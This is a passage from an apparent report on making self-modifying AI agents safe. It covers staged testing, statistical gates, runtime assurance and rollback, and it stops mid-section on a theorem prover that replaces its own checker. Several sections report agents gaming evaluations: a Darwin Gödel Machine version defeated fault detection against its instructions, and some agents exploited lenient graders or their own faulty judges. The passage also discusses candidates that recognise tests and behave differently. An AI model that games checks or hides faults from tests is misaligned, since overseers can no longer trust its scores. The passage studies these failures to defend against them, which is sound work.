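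### When an agent can become too many things

A self-modifying agent may also change so much that its data are no longer enough to learn from reliably. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when an agent that changes its own learning methods is still guaranteed to learn from examples. They use a standard definition, which requires that for any chosen accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to find a predictor nearly as good as the best available one, whatever the source of the data.

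Wang and colleagues prove that the learning guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if the family of all predictors that the agent could reach through its modifications has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures the capacity of a family of predictors. It is the largest number of points that the family can label with pluses and minuses in every possible way.

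In their example, the agent labels numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so it can fit any labels on d + 1 points. Suppose the agent has 20 examples and raises the degree by one whenever this improves the fit. By degree 19 it can fit all 20 labels perfectly, even if someone assigned them by tossing a coin, in which case it would be right about new numbers only half the time. If the designers cap the degree at 5, the VC dimension is 6, and a large enough sample will reveal when a polynomial labels new numbers badly. Without a cap, the agent can keep raising the degree until it perfectly fits a sample of any size, and each increase will look like an improvement.

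Wang and colleagues propose a gate that accepts a new predictor only if it belongs to a family of limited capacity, fixed in advance, and beats the old one on validation data by a margin. The margin covers the largest gap there could be between validation error and true error for any predictor in the family, plus a required gain τ. Because the margin covers the whole family at once, the agent can reuse the validation data to test any number of changes, but it can adopt only a limited number. If the error rate starts at 30 per cent, the best predictor in the family has an error rate of 10 per cent, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can adopt at most 20 changes.

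Any real agent satisfies the boundary trivially, because its memory is finite. A harness of at most 100 kilobytes has at most about 800,000 bits, so for tasks with yes-or-no answers, the VC dimension of the family of possible harnesses is at most about 800,000. But validation error scales with the square root of capacity divided by sample size, so the gate would need roughly eight billion examples to measure every possible harness to within one percentage point.

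The theorem also concerns the worst possible source of data. Large neural networks often learn well from far fewer examples than such bounds require, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Even if an agent exceeds the capacity limit, a gate can still use fresh data to confirm a particular improvement. If the gate freezes one candidate and then draws new tasks, the 59,000 paired tests from the first example are enough to confirm a two-point gain, no matter how many other versions of the agent were possible.

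## What does staged testing show, and what does it miss?

A gate that compares average scores can accept a candidate that completes more jobs but destroys a customer's database in one job out of 10,000. Developers hope to catch such faults by giving the candidate real work in stages and stopping as soon as a problem appears.

Suppose the coding agent handles 10,000 jobs a day. The table shows a plausible plan for testing it in stages. The last column gives the chance that each stage reveals the database fault, assuming test jobs trigger the fault as often as real jobs do.

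| Stage | What happens | What it can newly reveal | Jobs | Chance of revealing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The candidate does artificial tasks on an isolated computer | Crashes and forbidden actions | 200 | 2% |
| Replay | It repeats past jobs | Lost abilities, and trouble with requests that no test writer thought of | 2,000 | 18% |
| Shadow running | It receives live jobs alongside the incumbent, but nobody uses its results | Trouble with current jobs and data | 5,000 | 39% |
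| Small release | It does 1 per cent of the real work for ten days | The effects of its actions and people's reactions | 1,000 | 10% |
| Full release | It does all the work | Rare faults, and the effects of many copies acting at once | 10,000 a day | 63% on the first day |

The first four stages together use 8,200 jobs and have a 44 per cent chance of missing the fault. If they miss it, the agent would destroy about one database a day after full release.

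A sandbox is the right place to provoke dangerous actions, because they can't do real harm there, but it always leaves something out. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes an evaluation of the model GPT-6-Astra in which simulated time stopped while the model deliberated. The simulated robots moved for 8 to 76 seconds per task, while the model computed for 55 minutes on average. On a real humanoid robot, where time doesn't stop, deliberation took up about 90 per cent of each run. In another system, PlayWorld, long training inside a learned simulation kept raising the simulated reward while success on the real robot fell, because the controller had adapted to small errors in the simulation.

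Replaying past jobs protects what earlier versions could do. A candidate that fixes 15 past jobs and breaks 10 has a better average, but ten customers get worse results. To catch such losses, the robot system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) tests each retrained controller on the skills that earlier updates added, and keeps the current controller if the new one falls short. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) list improving a harness without such losses as an open problem in *Code as Agent Harness*. Even simple comparisons help. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a robot agent got worse within a few rounds when it accepted every revision of its harness. When each revision had to beat the current version, success on separate simulated tasks rose from 51 to 67 per cent.

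A recording contains only what followed from the old agent's actions. If the candidate asks the customer a different question, the recording doesn't include the customer's answer. Shadow running has a similar gap because the candidate's actions never take effect, so a file it "deletes" is still there at the next step. The consequences of the candidate's actions appear only in a real release, and a rollback may come too late to undo them.

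### How many clean trials does a small risk require?

Suppose the candidate fails on each job with probability p, independently of the other jobs. The chance that it completes n jobs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn). If p is 3/n, this is e⁻³, about 5 per cent. After n trials without a failure, developers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the candidate destroys a database at most once in a million jobs, they need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

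Short runs of success prove very little by this standard. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents wrote and improved control programs for real robots, and practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row. If the number of trials had been fixed at ten in advance, ten successes would only show that the failure rate is below 26 per cent. They show even less when the robot can keep trying until it gets ten in a row, since a program that fails one attempt in five will do so after about 42 attempts on average. The robots also succeeded less often on new scenes set up by people than they had during practice.

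In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did similar arithmetic for systems such as aircraft controls, using a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. That means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one test copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

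Such requirements can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises how hard it is to demonstrate such reliability by statistical testing.

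Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from the rate at which a program improves as its bugs are fixed. They used data from a program whose failure rate fell steeply as programmers fixed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so programmers fix them first. In tests of one command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th failure and the 130th, less than a fourfold improvement, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

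The coding agent is easier to test than an aircraft computer in one respect, because a company can run thousands of copies of it. Butler and Finelli assumed that developers could rarely afford more than ten test copies. If each test job takes an hour, 10,000 copies can finish three million jobs in under two weeks. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that act rarely but are quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, it could meet their target after 1.3 years of testing.

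Two weeks of testing may be acceptable before a major release, but not before every edit by an agent that edits itself ten times a day. Each edit creates a new system, and the previous version's clean record doesn't automatically carry over. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Proof could reduce the testing needed. If developers can prove that an edit affects only one tool, the earlier trials still count for jobs that don't use that tool.

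Yudkowsky has asked for a far smaller failure probability, 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for each self-modification. By the rule above, demonstrating this would take 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ trials without a failure, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Critics have replied that statistical testing can provide extreme confidence with far fewer trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.2 million independent tests are enough to measure an average success rate to within one percentage point, with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of error.

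That calculation is correct, but it bounds the error in an average, not the rate of disasters. At such small probabilities, the assumptions also matter more than the number of tests. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the tests don't resemble the real work, more tests of the same kind can't justify claiming a probability of disaster far below that.

### When the work changes

Statistical gates usually guarantee an improvement only for the tasks they sampled. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for an agent's past mixture of tasks and states that it does not extend to arbitrary future ones. Suppose 80 per cent of the coding agent's past jobs concerned small projects and 20 per cent large ones. A candidate that gains 6 points on small projects and loses 10 on large ones improves the average by 2.8 points, so the gate correctly accepts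 it. If half of next month's jobs concern large projects, the same change lowers the average by 2 points. Developers can notice this only if they score the two kinds of job separately and continue measuring after release.

Sometimes the change itself causes the shift, as when users give harder jobs to an agent that has become faster. A trial can also leave traces in the agent's memory. The robot system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* writes advice to itself after each attempt. If a candidate controller fails during its trial, the system records advice against using the controller. Once the old controller is restored, this advice would steer the system away from something that works. The designers therefore mark the advice so that the system can retest it later, but they don't delete it because the old controller may have the same weakness.

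Successful changes can spread beyond the conditions that made them safe. Wei and colleagues describe how one team's workaround may reach other teams in a company that have different permissions or data. The first team's agent may be allowed to overwrite a shared folder where the second team keeps its only backups. If many teams adopt the same faulty procedure, their agents will make the same mistakes, which are then harder to detect by comparing results. Releasing a change to a few teams at a time and recording which version each team uses limits the damage.

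### Updates that are safe only separately

Two updates can each pass every test and still do harm together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one update adds Bob to a group with access to all stored bank accounts, and another stores a new account. Neither update is harmful by itself, but together they give Bob access to an account he should not be able to use.

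To find real cases, the researchers let established methods update an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. They paired updates to different components and ran the agent with neither update, with each alone, and with both. A pair counted only if the first three runs were safe and each update left the agent useful. For triples, every smaller combination also had to be safe.

| Benchmark | Pairs unsafe together | Triples unsafe together |
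|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 22 of 157 | 15 of 138 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 3 of 578 |

All the runs used one language model, Qwen3-32B, and the researchers were not trying to estimate how common such failures are in practice. The rates also differ almost tenfold between the two larger sets of pairs. But the 43 unsafe pairs still show that approving updates one by one does not make the whole harness safe.

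A gate that tests the complete candidate tests two updated parts together only if some task uses both. One method that revalidated the whole harness still let through 6 of the 22 failures on the banking tasks. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 100 updates form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

The researchers instead built a monitor that keeps a map of which parts of the harness might interact, and checks an action only when those parts come together. With this monitor, 3 of the 43 pairwise failures remained, and it checked 20 to 34 per cent of the agent's actions, depending on the benchmark. Checking every action left one failure and took three to five times as much extra time. The monitor relies on a language model to identify plausible interactions, so it can miss a combination that the model classifies as harmless.

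### When the judge is wrong

Each stage needs an evaluator to decide whether the candidate did well, and one that works for one version may not work for the next. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that learns to grasp objects. While the robot mostly misses, a sensor that detects whether the object has left the table is a good evaluator. A later version may lift every object but crush some of them, and the sensor will still count every attempt as a success. Designers can add a force sensor, but they then have to test the new evaluator on old failures as well as recent ones, because it may no longer recognise the old ones.

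An agent may also create a faulty test of its own success. In simulated experiments with SEAR, Wang and colleagues let agents practise without instructions or an outside judge. One agent saved a program for deciding whether its own attempts had succeeded. The program later marked 699 attempts as successful, but 91 per cent of them had failed. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, while two similar runs without the program reached 15.5 and 23.6 per cent.

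A system can pass a long series of tests without making progress on its task. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* also describes a simulated study of a robot that acquired new skills over 123 rounds. Changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never managed the task it was supposed to learn. Its perception could not represent a relation between objects that the task required, and the agent partly optimised for its judge's errors.

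Stages that share a judge also share its mistakes. *No Free Checker* (2026) points out that one error in a robot's verifier can affect the training data, the candidate ranking, the reward and the decision to allow an action, and that the error looks like a correct result each time. A candidate that has passed a sandbox test, a replay and a shadow run may in effect have passed the same test three times. An independent judge at one of the stages would be more useful than extra trials with the shared one.

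Wei and colleagues calculate the extra margin a candidate needs when the judge is imperfect. If the judge's measure of each version's performance can be wrong by up to η, the candidate's measured lead must exceed the usual allowance for sampling error by a further 2η, because the judge may overrate the candidate by η and underrate the incumbent by η. With a judge that can be 3 points out, a candidate needs 6 extra points, which would rule out most of the improvements that self-modifying agents find one at a time. Only a more accurate judge can reduce this margin, however many tests designers run. To know η, they need independent evidence such as human assessments.

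### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system that rewrites itself based on test results is a coding agent described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with programming benchmarks. The first agent is a language model with fixed weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

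Fully testing every version would have been too expensive, so the researchers tested in stages. Each version first attempted 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. If it showed it could edit code, it attempted 50 more. A version that solved over 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two then attempted another 140. All the tests ran in a sandbox, so they did not show the effects of real use.

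After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best version solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, a gain nearly a third smaller. Such a gap is to be expected when a search picks the best of many versions by their scores on a few tasks.

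The rest of the gain was not specific to those tasks. The version that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting score, although the search had never used Polyglot. The improvements also worked with another language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

The researchers also found that the search did better when it could build on an archive of earlier versions than when it always built on the latest one. Two versions in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a gate that required every version to beat its parent would have prevented that agent from being found. Designers can let a search keep weaker versions in a sandbox, where no users are exposed to them, and apply the strict test only to the version they want to release.

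*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform, which brings it closer to Schmidhuber's idea of judging a rewrite by everything that follows from it. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, so tests before release cover only its starting version.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in which the language model reported using tools it had not used. A program scored each version on three tasks, with 2 as a perfect score. One version reached 1.67 through real improvements. Another reached 2 after only two modifications, but it had defeated the fault detection, against its instructions, and the fault remained. A gate based on the score would have selected this second version over the first.

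The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agent, and they found that gaming was more frequent when the agent could see it. But hiding the program did not protect the evidence it relied on. Wei and colleagues therefore include the records that support a score in the part of the system that no candidate may change.

### Candidates that exploit or recognise a test

More recent agents also do better on tests they can practise on than on hidden ones. In RLE-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes, coding agents improved their scores on evaluations they could query, then lost between 19 and 41 points out of 100 on hidden variations of the simulated conditions. Much of this gap may be ordinary overfitting rather than cheating. In the SEAR experiments, however, agents found ways around a judge that ran separately from them and held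 its own test cases. Wei and colleagues warn that protecting the judge does not prevent gaming, because a candidate can exploit differences between what the score measures and what it is meant to measure without tampering with the judge.

Fresh, hidden tasks make it harder to exploit a particular test, but they do not help if the candidate can tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced the exhaust gases only while the test was running. The laboratory results were accurate, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

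The 3/n rule fails in the same way. Suppose a candidate misbehaves on 1 per cent of the jobs it does not recognise as tests, and recognises 99 per cent of the test jobs. In testing it misbehaves on only one job in 10,000, so it has a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. The rule would then put its failure rate at no more than 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the true rate in use.

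The later stages are harder for an agent to recognise as tests. Shadow running uses real jobs, although a capable agent might notice that its actions have no effect. In a small release, the agent does real work, so it can't hide a fault just by recognising tests. But it could still behave differently once it handles more of the work, or after a certain date. A limit that engineers have proved for the surrounding framework, such as the $100 spending cap, holds whether or not the agent can tell a test from real use.

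## What can automatic rollback guarantee?

A deployed version of an agent may do harm before developers notice that it is faulty. A rollback restores the earlier version, but not a database that the faulty one destroyed. Control engineers have a stronger result for a different kind of fallback, a backup that takes over before the harm occurs. Such a backup can keep a machine safe whatever its main controller does, even if that controller rewrites itself.

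### A backup that takes over in time

The result concerns the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed to upgrade software while it was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. Running several copies of the software and following the majority doesn't solve this, because upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect, while a bug in an upgraded majority can bring down the whole system. Simplex instead combines the new software with a simple, trusted backup and a switch. In one demonstration, a computer balanced an upright pendulum while members of the audience rewrote its control program, and they could insert any bug without making the control worse.

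In 2001 Sha called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". According to Crenshaw (2008), it combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of a slow, verified sorting program and a fast, unverified one. The fast program is allowed only to rearrange the list, and a simple check shows whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

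A moving machine is harder, because often nobody can check whether a command is the right one. But it is enough to check that the backup could still cope after the command. The states from which the backup can keep the machine safe form the recoverable set, R. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, apply the method to controllers that are neural networks. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the machine is in state s and takes action a, and let β(s) be the action the backup would take. Then R is the largest set with two properties:

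1. No state in R is unsafe.
2. If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

Their example is a rover whose backup brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it is in R if every obstacle is further away than that. Suppose it is moving at 4 metres per second, 4.5 metres from a wall, and can accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 4 metres to stop. If it keeps its speed for the next tenth of a second, the wall will be 4.1 metres away and it can still stop. If it accelerates instead, the wall will be 4.09 metres away and it will need 4.41 metres to stop. The switch therefore allows the first command and replaces the second with the backup's command to brake.

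The safety proof is by induction over steps. Suppose the rover is in R at some step. If the controller's command would keep it in R, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise the backup acts, and the rover stays in R by the second property. A rover that starts in R therefore never leaves it, and by the first property it never reaches an unsafe state.

The proof assumes nothing about how the controller chooses its commands, so it holds even if the controller learns, rewrites itself or tries to crash the machine. But it guarantees the safety of the whole machine, not the controller by itself. Phan and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated pendulum in two ways. In one, the backup replaced every unrecoverable action with its own, and the controller learned from the replacement. These controllers still proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs. Controllers that were instead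 penalized for such actions proposed none. An agent that improves itself behind a safeguard may likewise come to depend on it.

### Why the theorem seldom covers a language-model agent

To use the theorem, engineers need a known recoverable set, a limit on what one step can do, an alarm that comes in time and a switch that works. The switch is easy to provide for the coding agent. A program outside the agent can quickly restore the old harness or weights, as long as the agent can't interfere with it. However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex is safe only if the backup and the switch run correctly in every control cycle. For the coding agent, this means checking before every action, not just monitoring the logs afterwards.

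The recoverable set is usually unknown. The rover's backup steers the rover, but a rollback only replaces the agent and doesn't undo its actions. If the candidate has moved half of a customer's database to a new server, the incumbent returns to a half-moved database, which it may never have encountered in testing. The incumbent also isn't a proven backup. Engineers can still define the set for narrow properties. For example, a state might be recoverable if a complete copy of every database exists where the agent can't reach it, and the backup would be a small program that restores the copies. But nobody can define the set of states from which a program could prevent all harm to people.

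A single step by the coding agent also has no natural limit on its effects. A rover can't move far in a tenth of a second, so engineers can build in a safety margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a margin based on the fastest possible change of state and the length of a step. But a single command from the coding agent can delete a database or publish a password, so engineers have to set limits themselves, such as the $100 spending cap that they can prove the agent's framework enforces.

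The alarm is the hardest requirement. Phan and colleagues assume that the backup and the controller can observe the full state of the machine. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove what happens when a gate can't. Suppose deleting a database is harmless if a second copy exists and disastrous otherwise. Let 1 − β be the probability that the gate permits the harmless deletion, and α the probability that it permits the disastrous one. Let δ measure how well its observations distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

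α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the cases look identical, a gate that permits 90 per cent of harmless deletions also permits at least 90 per cent of disastrous ones. If δ is 0.3, it still permits at least 60 per cent of them. More careful reasoning about the same observations can't lower these minimums. To avoid them, the gate has to check for the second copy or refuse both deletions.

Wan and colleagues also extend the Simplex theorem to gates that can make mistakes. The gate must fix the set of permitted actions before the agent chooses one, and the backup takes over if the agent chooses any other action. The probability of harm is at most the remaining risk in the backup's safety case plus the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the permitted set contains an unsafe action. This bound holds even if the agent is replaced mid-run by any other agent, including a hostile one.

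Testing each proposed action separately gives no such guarantee, because the risk of error grows with each attempt, just as it does over a series of changes. Language-model agents routinely try again after a rejection, so an action that should be rejected can eventually pass the test by chance.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such safety methods to language-model agents as an open question. For now, the theorem applies to an agent only where the agent's framework creates the conditions that physics provides for a rover.

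### A limit on the harm before a rollback

If the alarm may come after the harm has begun, developers can still limit the total:

harm ≤ share of traffic × actions per hour × hours to detection × greatest harm per action

Suppose all copies of the coding agent together perform 6,000 actions an hour, and a candidate handles 1 per cent of them. Suppose also that monitoring detects any fault and completes the rollback within two hours, and that the framework blocks any action that could cost more than $50. The candidate can then do at most 0.01 × 6,000 × 2 × $50 = $6,000 of harm. If it handled every action, the limit would be $600,000.

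This assumes that every action does the greatest possible harm, so the actual loss would usually be much smaller. But the calculation is a guarantee only if every factor is a true upper limit. An average detection time of two hours isn't enough, because a serious fault may take a month to detect. The time must also include any delay before the agent's last commands stop taking effect. Finally, the total harm must be no greater than the sum of the harms from each action. Two $50 payments cost $100, but two changes to access rights that are harmless separately can together expose every customer's account.

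The bound guarantees nothing if the harm per action has no limit. An agent that can destroy a customer's only database, or publish the customer's secrets, can do so with its first action. Giving the candidate 0.01 per cent of the traffic instead of 1 per cent makes this less likely on any given day, but doesn't limit the loss if it happens.

Developers can sometimes create a limit by delaying an action's effect. If the system holds the agent's emails for three hours and monitoring detects faulty ones within two, a rollback can delete those before they go out. This works only if the monitor can recognise the fault in an unsent email, and it also delays every correct email.

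### What a rollback can restore

Code, weights and saved state are data, so developers can restore them exactly from a complete copy. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the same point about an agent's context, the text it is currently working with, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point. Rollback can't recover the computing time already used, and it can only partly reverse effects on the outside world. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that restoring a robot's software doesn't repair an object it has broken or undo the wear on its gripper. A payment may be recoverable only if the recipient cooperates. People who have read leaked data still know it, and a customer who has received an insulting email may leave.

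*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies 536 AI agent tools by how far their effects can be undone.

| Class | What recovery requires | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | 333 |
| Restorable | A full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action that leads to an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | 18 |
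| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | 115 |

By these ratings, 57 per cent of the tools that change anything are irreversible, but the ratings are only drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, he agreed with the draft on 75, rated 67 as less reversible and rated six as more reversible. One reason for the differences was disagreement about whether to assume that an outsider might see a change.

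A gate can require a person's approval before every action in the last three classes, but it would interrupt people often. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a gate to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, and it would have required approval 1,904 times. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without needing approval. People who have to approve that many harmless actions may stop reading the requests carefully.

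### Compensating transactions

Database engineers faced the same problem with long transactions, which can't keep everything locked until the last step succeeds. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing such a transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and giving each a compensating transaction that counteracts it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order.

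Suppose the coding agent rents a server, copies a customer's data to it and then tries to charge the customer's card. The charge fails, so the system deletes the copy and then cancels the server. It deletes the copy first because it couldn't make sure the copy was gone after cancelling the server. If every compensating transaction works, the saga ends either complete or fully compensated. But this doesn't guarantee that everything is restored to its original state. The copy is gone, but the rental fee may be lost, and anyone who read the copy before it was deleted still knows what it contained.

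*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that bring this method to language-model agents. When SagaLLM plans a task, a language model writes the compensating actions, so they may contain mistakes. STRATUS records its actions, and an undo agent reverses them if a severity measure shows that the problem has worsened. Before the agent carries out an action, POLAR itself looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse it. This order is safer for irreversible actions, since a list of past actions is no help if the last one has no inverse.

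Undoing an agent's actions is even harder when many agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that one agent's actions may be interleaved with another's, so undoing the first agent's work may require changes to the second's. The system must also have recorded each action when it happened. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for undoing external effects were even rarer. Developers who install a standard rollback for an agent's code therefore shouldn't assume that anything will reverse the agent's actions.

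### MOSS and the Infinity Machine

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the source code of a working agent. The system collects conversations that went badly, has an external coding agent write a fix, tries the new version on the same tasks in isolation, and waits for the user's approval. After the new version replaces the old one, a supervising program outside the agent runs four health checks every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. They test whether the new version is running, whether it has recently signaled that it is active, and whether it answers two status requests. If it passes the checks three times in a row, the replacement is final. Otherwise, the supervisor restores the last version known to work.

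Three passes can take less than 20 seconds, so this rollback protects users against a version that won't start, but not against one that deletes the wrong file a week later. MOSS also keeps the agent's memory and the user's credentials in separate storage, which it carries over from version to version. This preserves the user's history, but restoring the old program wouldn't remove a false memory the new one wrote there. In their later theory of harness changes, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that even with approval and rollback, the new agent may do worse on tasks the old one did well.

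The user's approval is therefore the main protection against such losses. The user can read the plan, the code and the test results before approving a change, but few users could judge the 177 new lines of code in the published example. That change raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.61 on the same four tasks that had guided the rewrite, and the researchers had the system approve it automatically. The example therefore provides no evidence about either safeguard.

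The Infinity Machine, a research agent, relies more on fixed grading. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) divides the agent into a kernel, which the agent can't change, and a "genome" of prompts, tools and procedures, which it can. The kernel contains the scoring programs, the hidden test data and an archive of every earlier version. The kernel accepts an edit only if the score falls by no more than 0.03 on both visible and hidden tasks, and the cost is at most 1.5 times the current version's. If an edit raises the score by more than 0.3, as in the MOSS example, the kernel holds it for human review, because so large a gain may come from a flaw in the test.

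The archive makes every change to the genome reversible, but someone has to know that a change was bad. In one run where agents also wrote the scoring program, the score was inverted and none of the checks detected it. A rollback triggered by falling scores would have removed the better versions and kept the worse ones. Agents also exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round. Ganesan reports only one attempt by the system to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and the gate rejected it because of its cost, so rollback of a harmful self-modification remains untested in that system.

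### Faults that come to light late

Rollback is simplest when the faulty change is the latest one. Waghmare and Sufi tested rollback after later work had been added. An agent edited a file, and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the version saved before the agent's edit removed both edits. A program that compared the saved version, the agent's version and the current version removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits affected the same line, a person had to decide what to keep. In Git, a common tool for tracking versions of code, going back one step removed the colleague's edit and left the agent's in place.

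A self-modifying agent can build later changes on a faulty one. Suppose the coding agent makes ten changes a day, and each has a 2 per cent chance of relying directly on any given earlier change. If developers discover a faulty change after one day, on average about 0.2 later changes depend on it, directly or through others. After two weeks and 140 changes, the average could be as high as 15, because each dependent change can have dependents of its own. Wei and colleagues warn that changed outputs and shared data can also spread a fault beyond the part of the harness that the agent edited, so a record of the files edited in each change won't show every dependency.

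Developers then have three options. They can return to the version before the fault and lose two weeks of improvements. That version passed its tests at the time, but the agent's work may have changed since, and the old version may be unable to read data that later versions saved in a new format. They can remove only the faulty change and everything that depends on it, but this creates a combination that nobody has tested. Or they can keep the current version and repair it, which means adopting another change. The second and third options each produce a new candidate, which needs to pass the gate like any other.

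Sometimes there is no single change to remove. In bio-creep, a gate that permits small losses lets them add up to a gradual decline, and no change looks worth reversing on its own.

Developers can prepare for late discoveries by keeping old versions and saved data for longer than a fault is likely to stay hidden. For example, if a fault corrupts one customer record a day and goes unnoticed for forty days, but developers keep backups for only thirty, every remaining backup will contain corrupted records.

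## Can the checker itself be changed safely?

The guarantees for statistical gates and automatic rollback assume a protected layer that the agent can't alter. Even designs meant to give the agent as much freedom as possible keep such a layer. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) lets a language model rewrite any part of its harness, starting from 49 lines of code. But the model can't change the program that carries out its commands and records its runs, the benchmark graders, or a few fixed checks on each edit.

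A protected layer that never changes will become outdated. Suppose the coding agent's gate tests it on repairs to single files. A year later the agent also moves customers' databases between servers, and none of the gate's tasks would reveal a lost backup. The gate needs new tasks, and the agent may by then be the best at writing them. However, as Wu and colleagues point out, the gate's guarantee doesn't cover changes to the gate itself, which need their own argument. The new gate must also count the risk the old one has already used. If the old gate has used 4 per cent of risk from a budget of 5 per cent, and the new one starts with a full budget, the total risk may reach 9 per cent.

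### A theorem prover that replaces its own checker

This problem has a complete solution for one kind of checker. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, a program that finds and checks formal proofs and can replace its own proof checker with a more powerful one.

Milawa starts with a Level 1 checker of about 800 lines, short enough for people to verify by reading it. This checker accepts only the most basic steps of Milawa's logic, so proofs written for it are enormous. For example, getting from "(A or B) or C" to "A or (B or C)" takes eight steps. The Level 2 checker accepts this as a single step, along with other common shortcuts.

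Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain how Milawa decides whether to adopt a new checker. The current checker must first accept a proof of a statement called the fidelity claim:

whenever the new checker accepts a proof of φ, there exists a proof of φ that the Level 1 checker accepts

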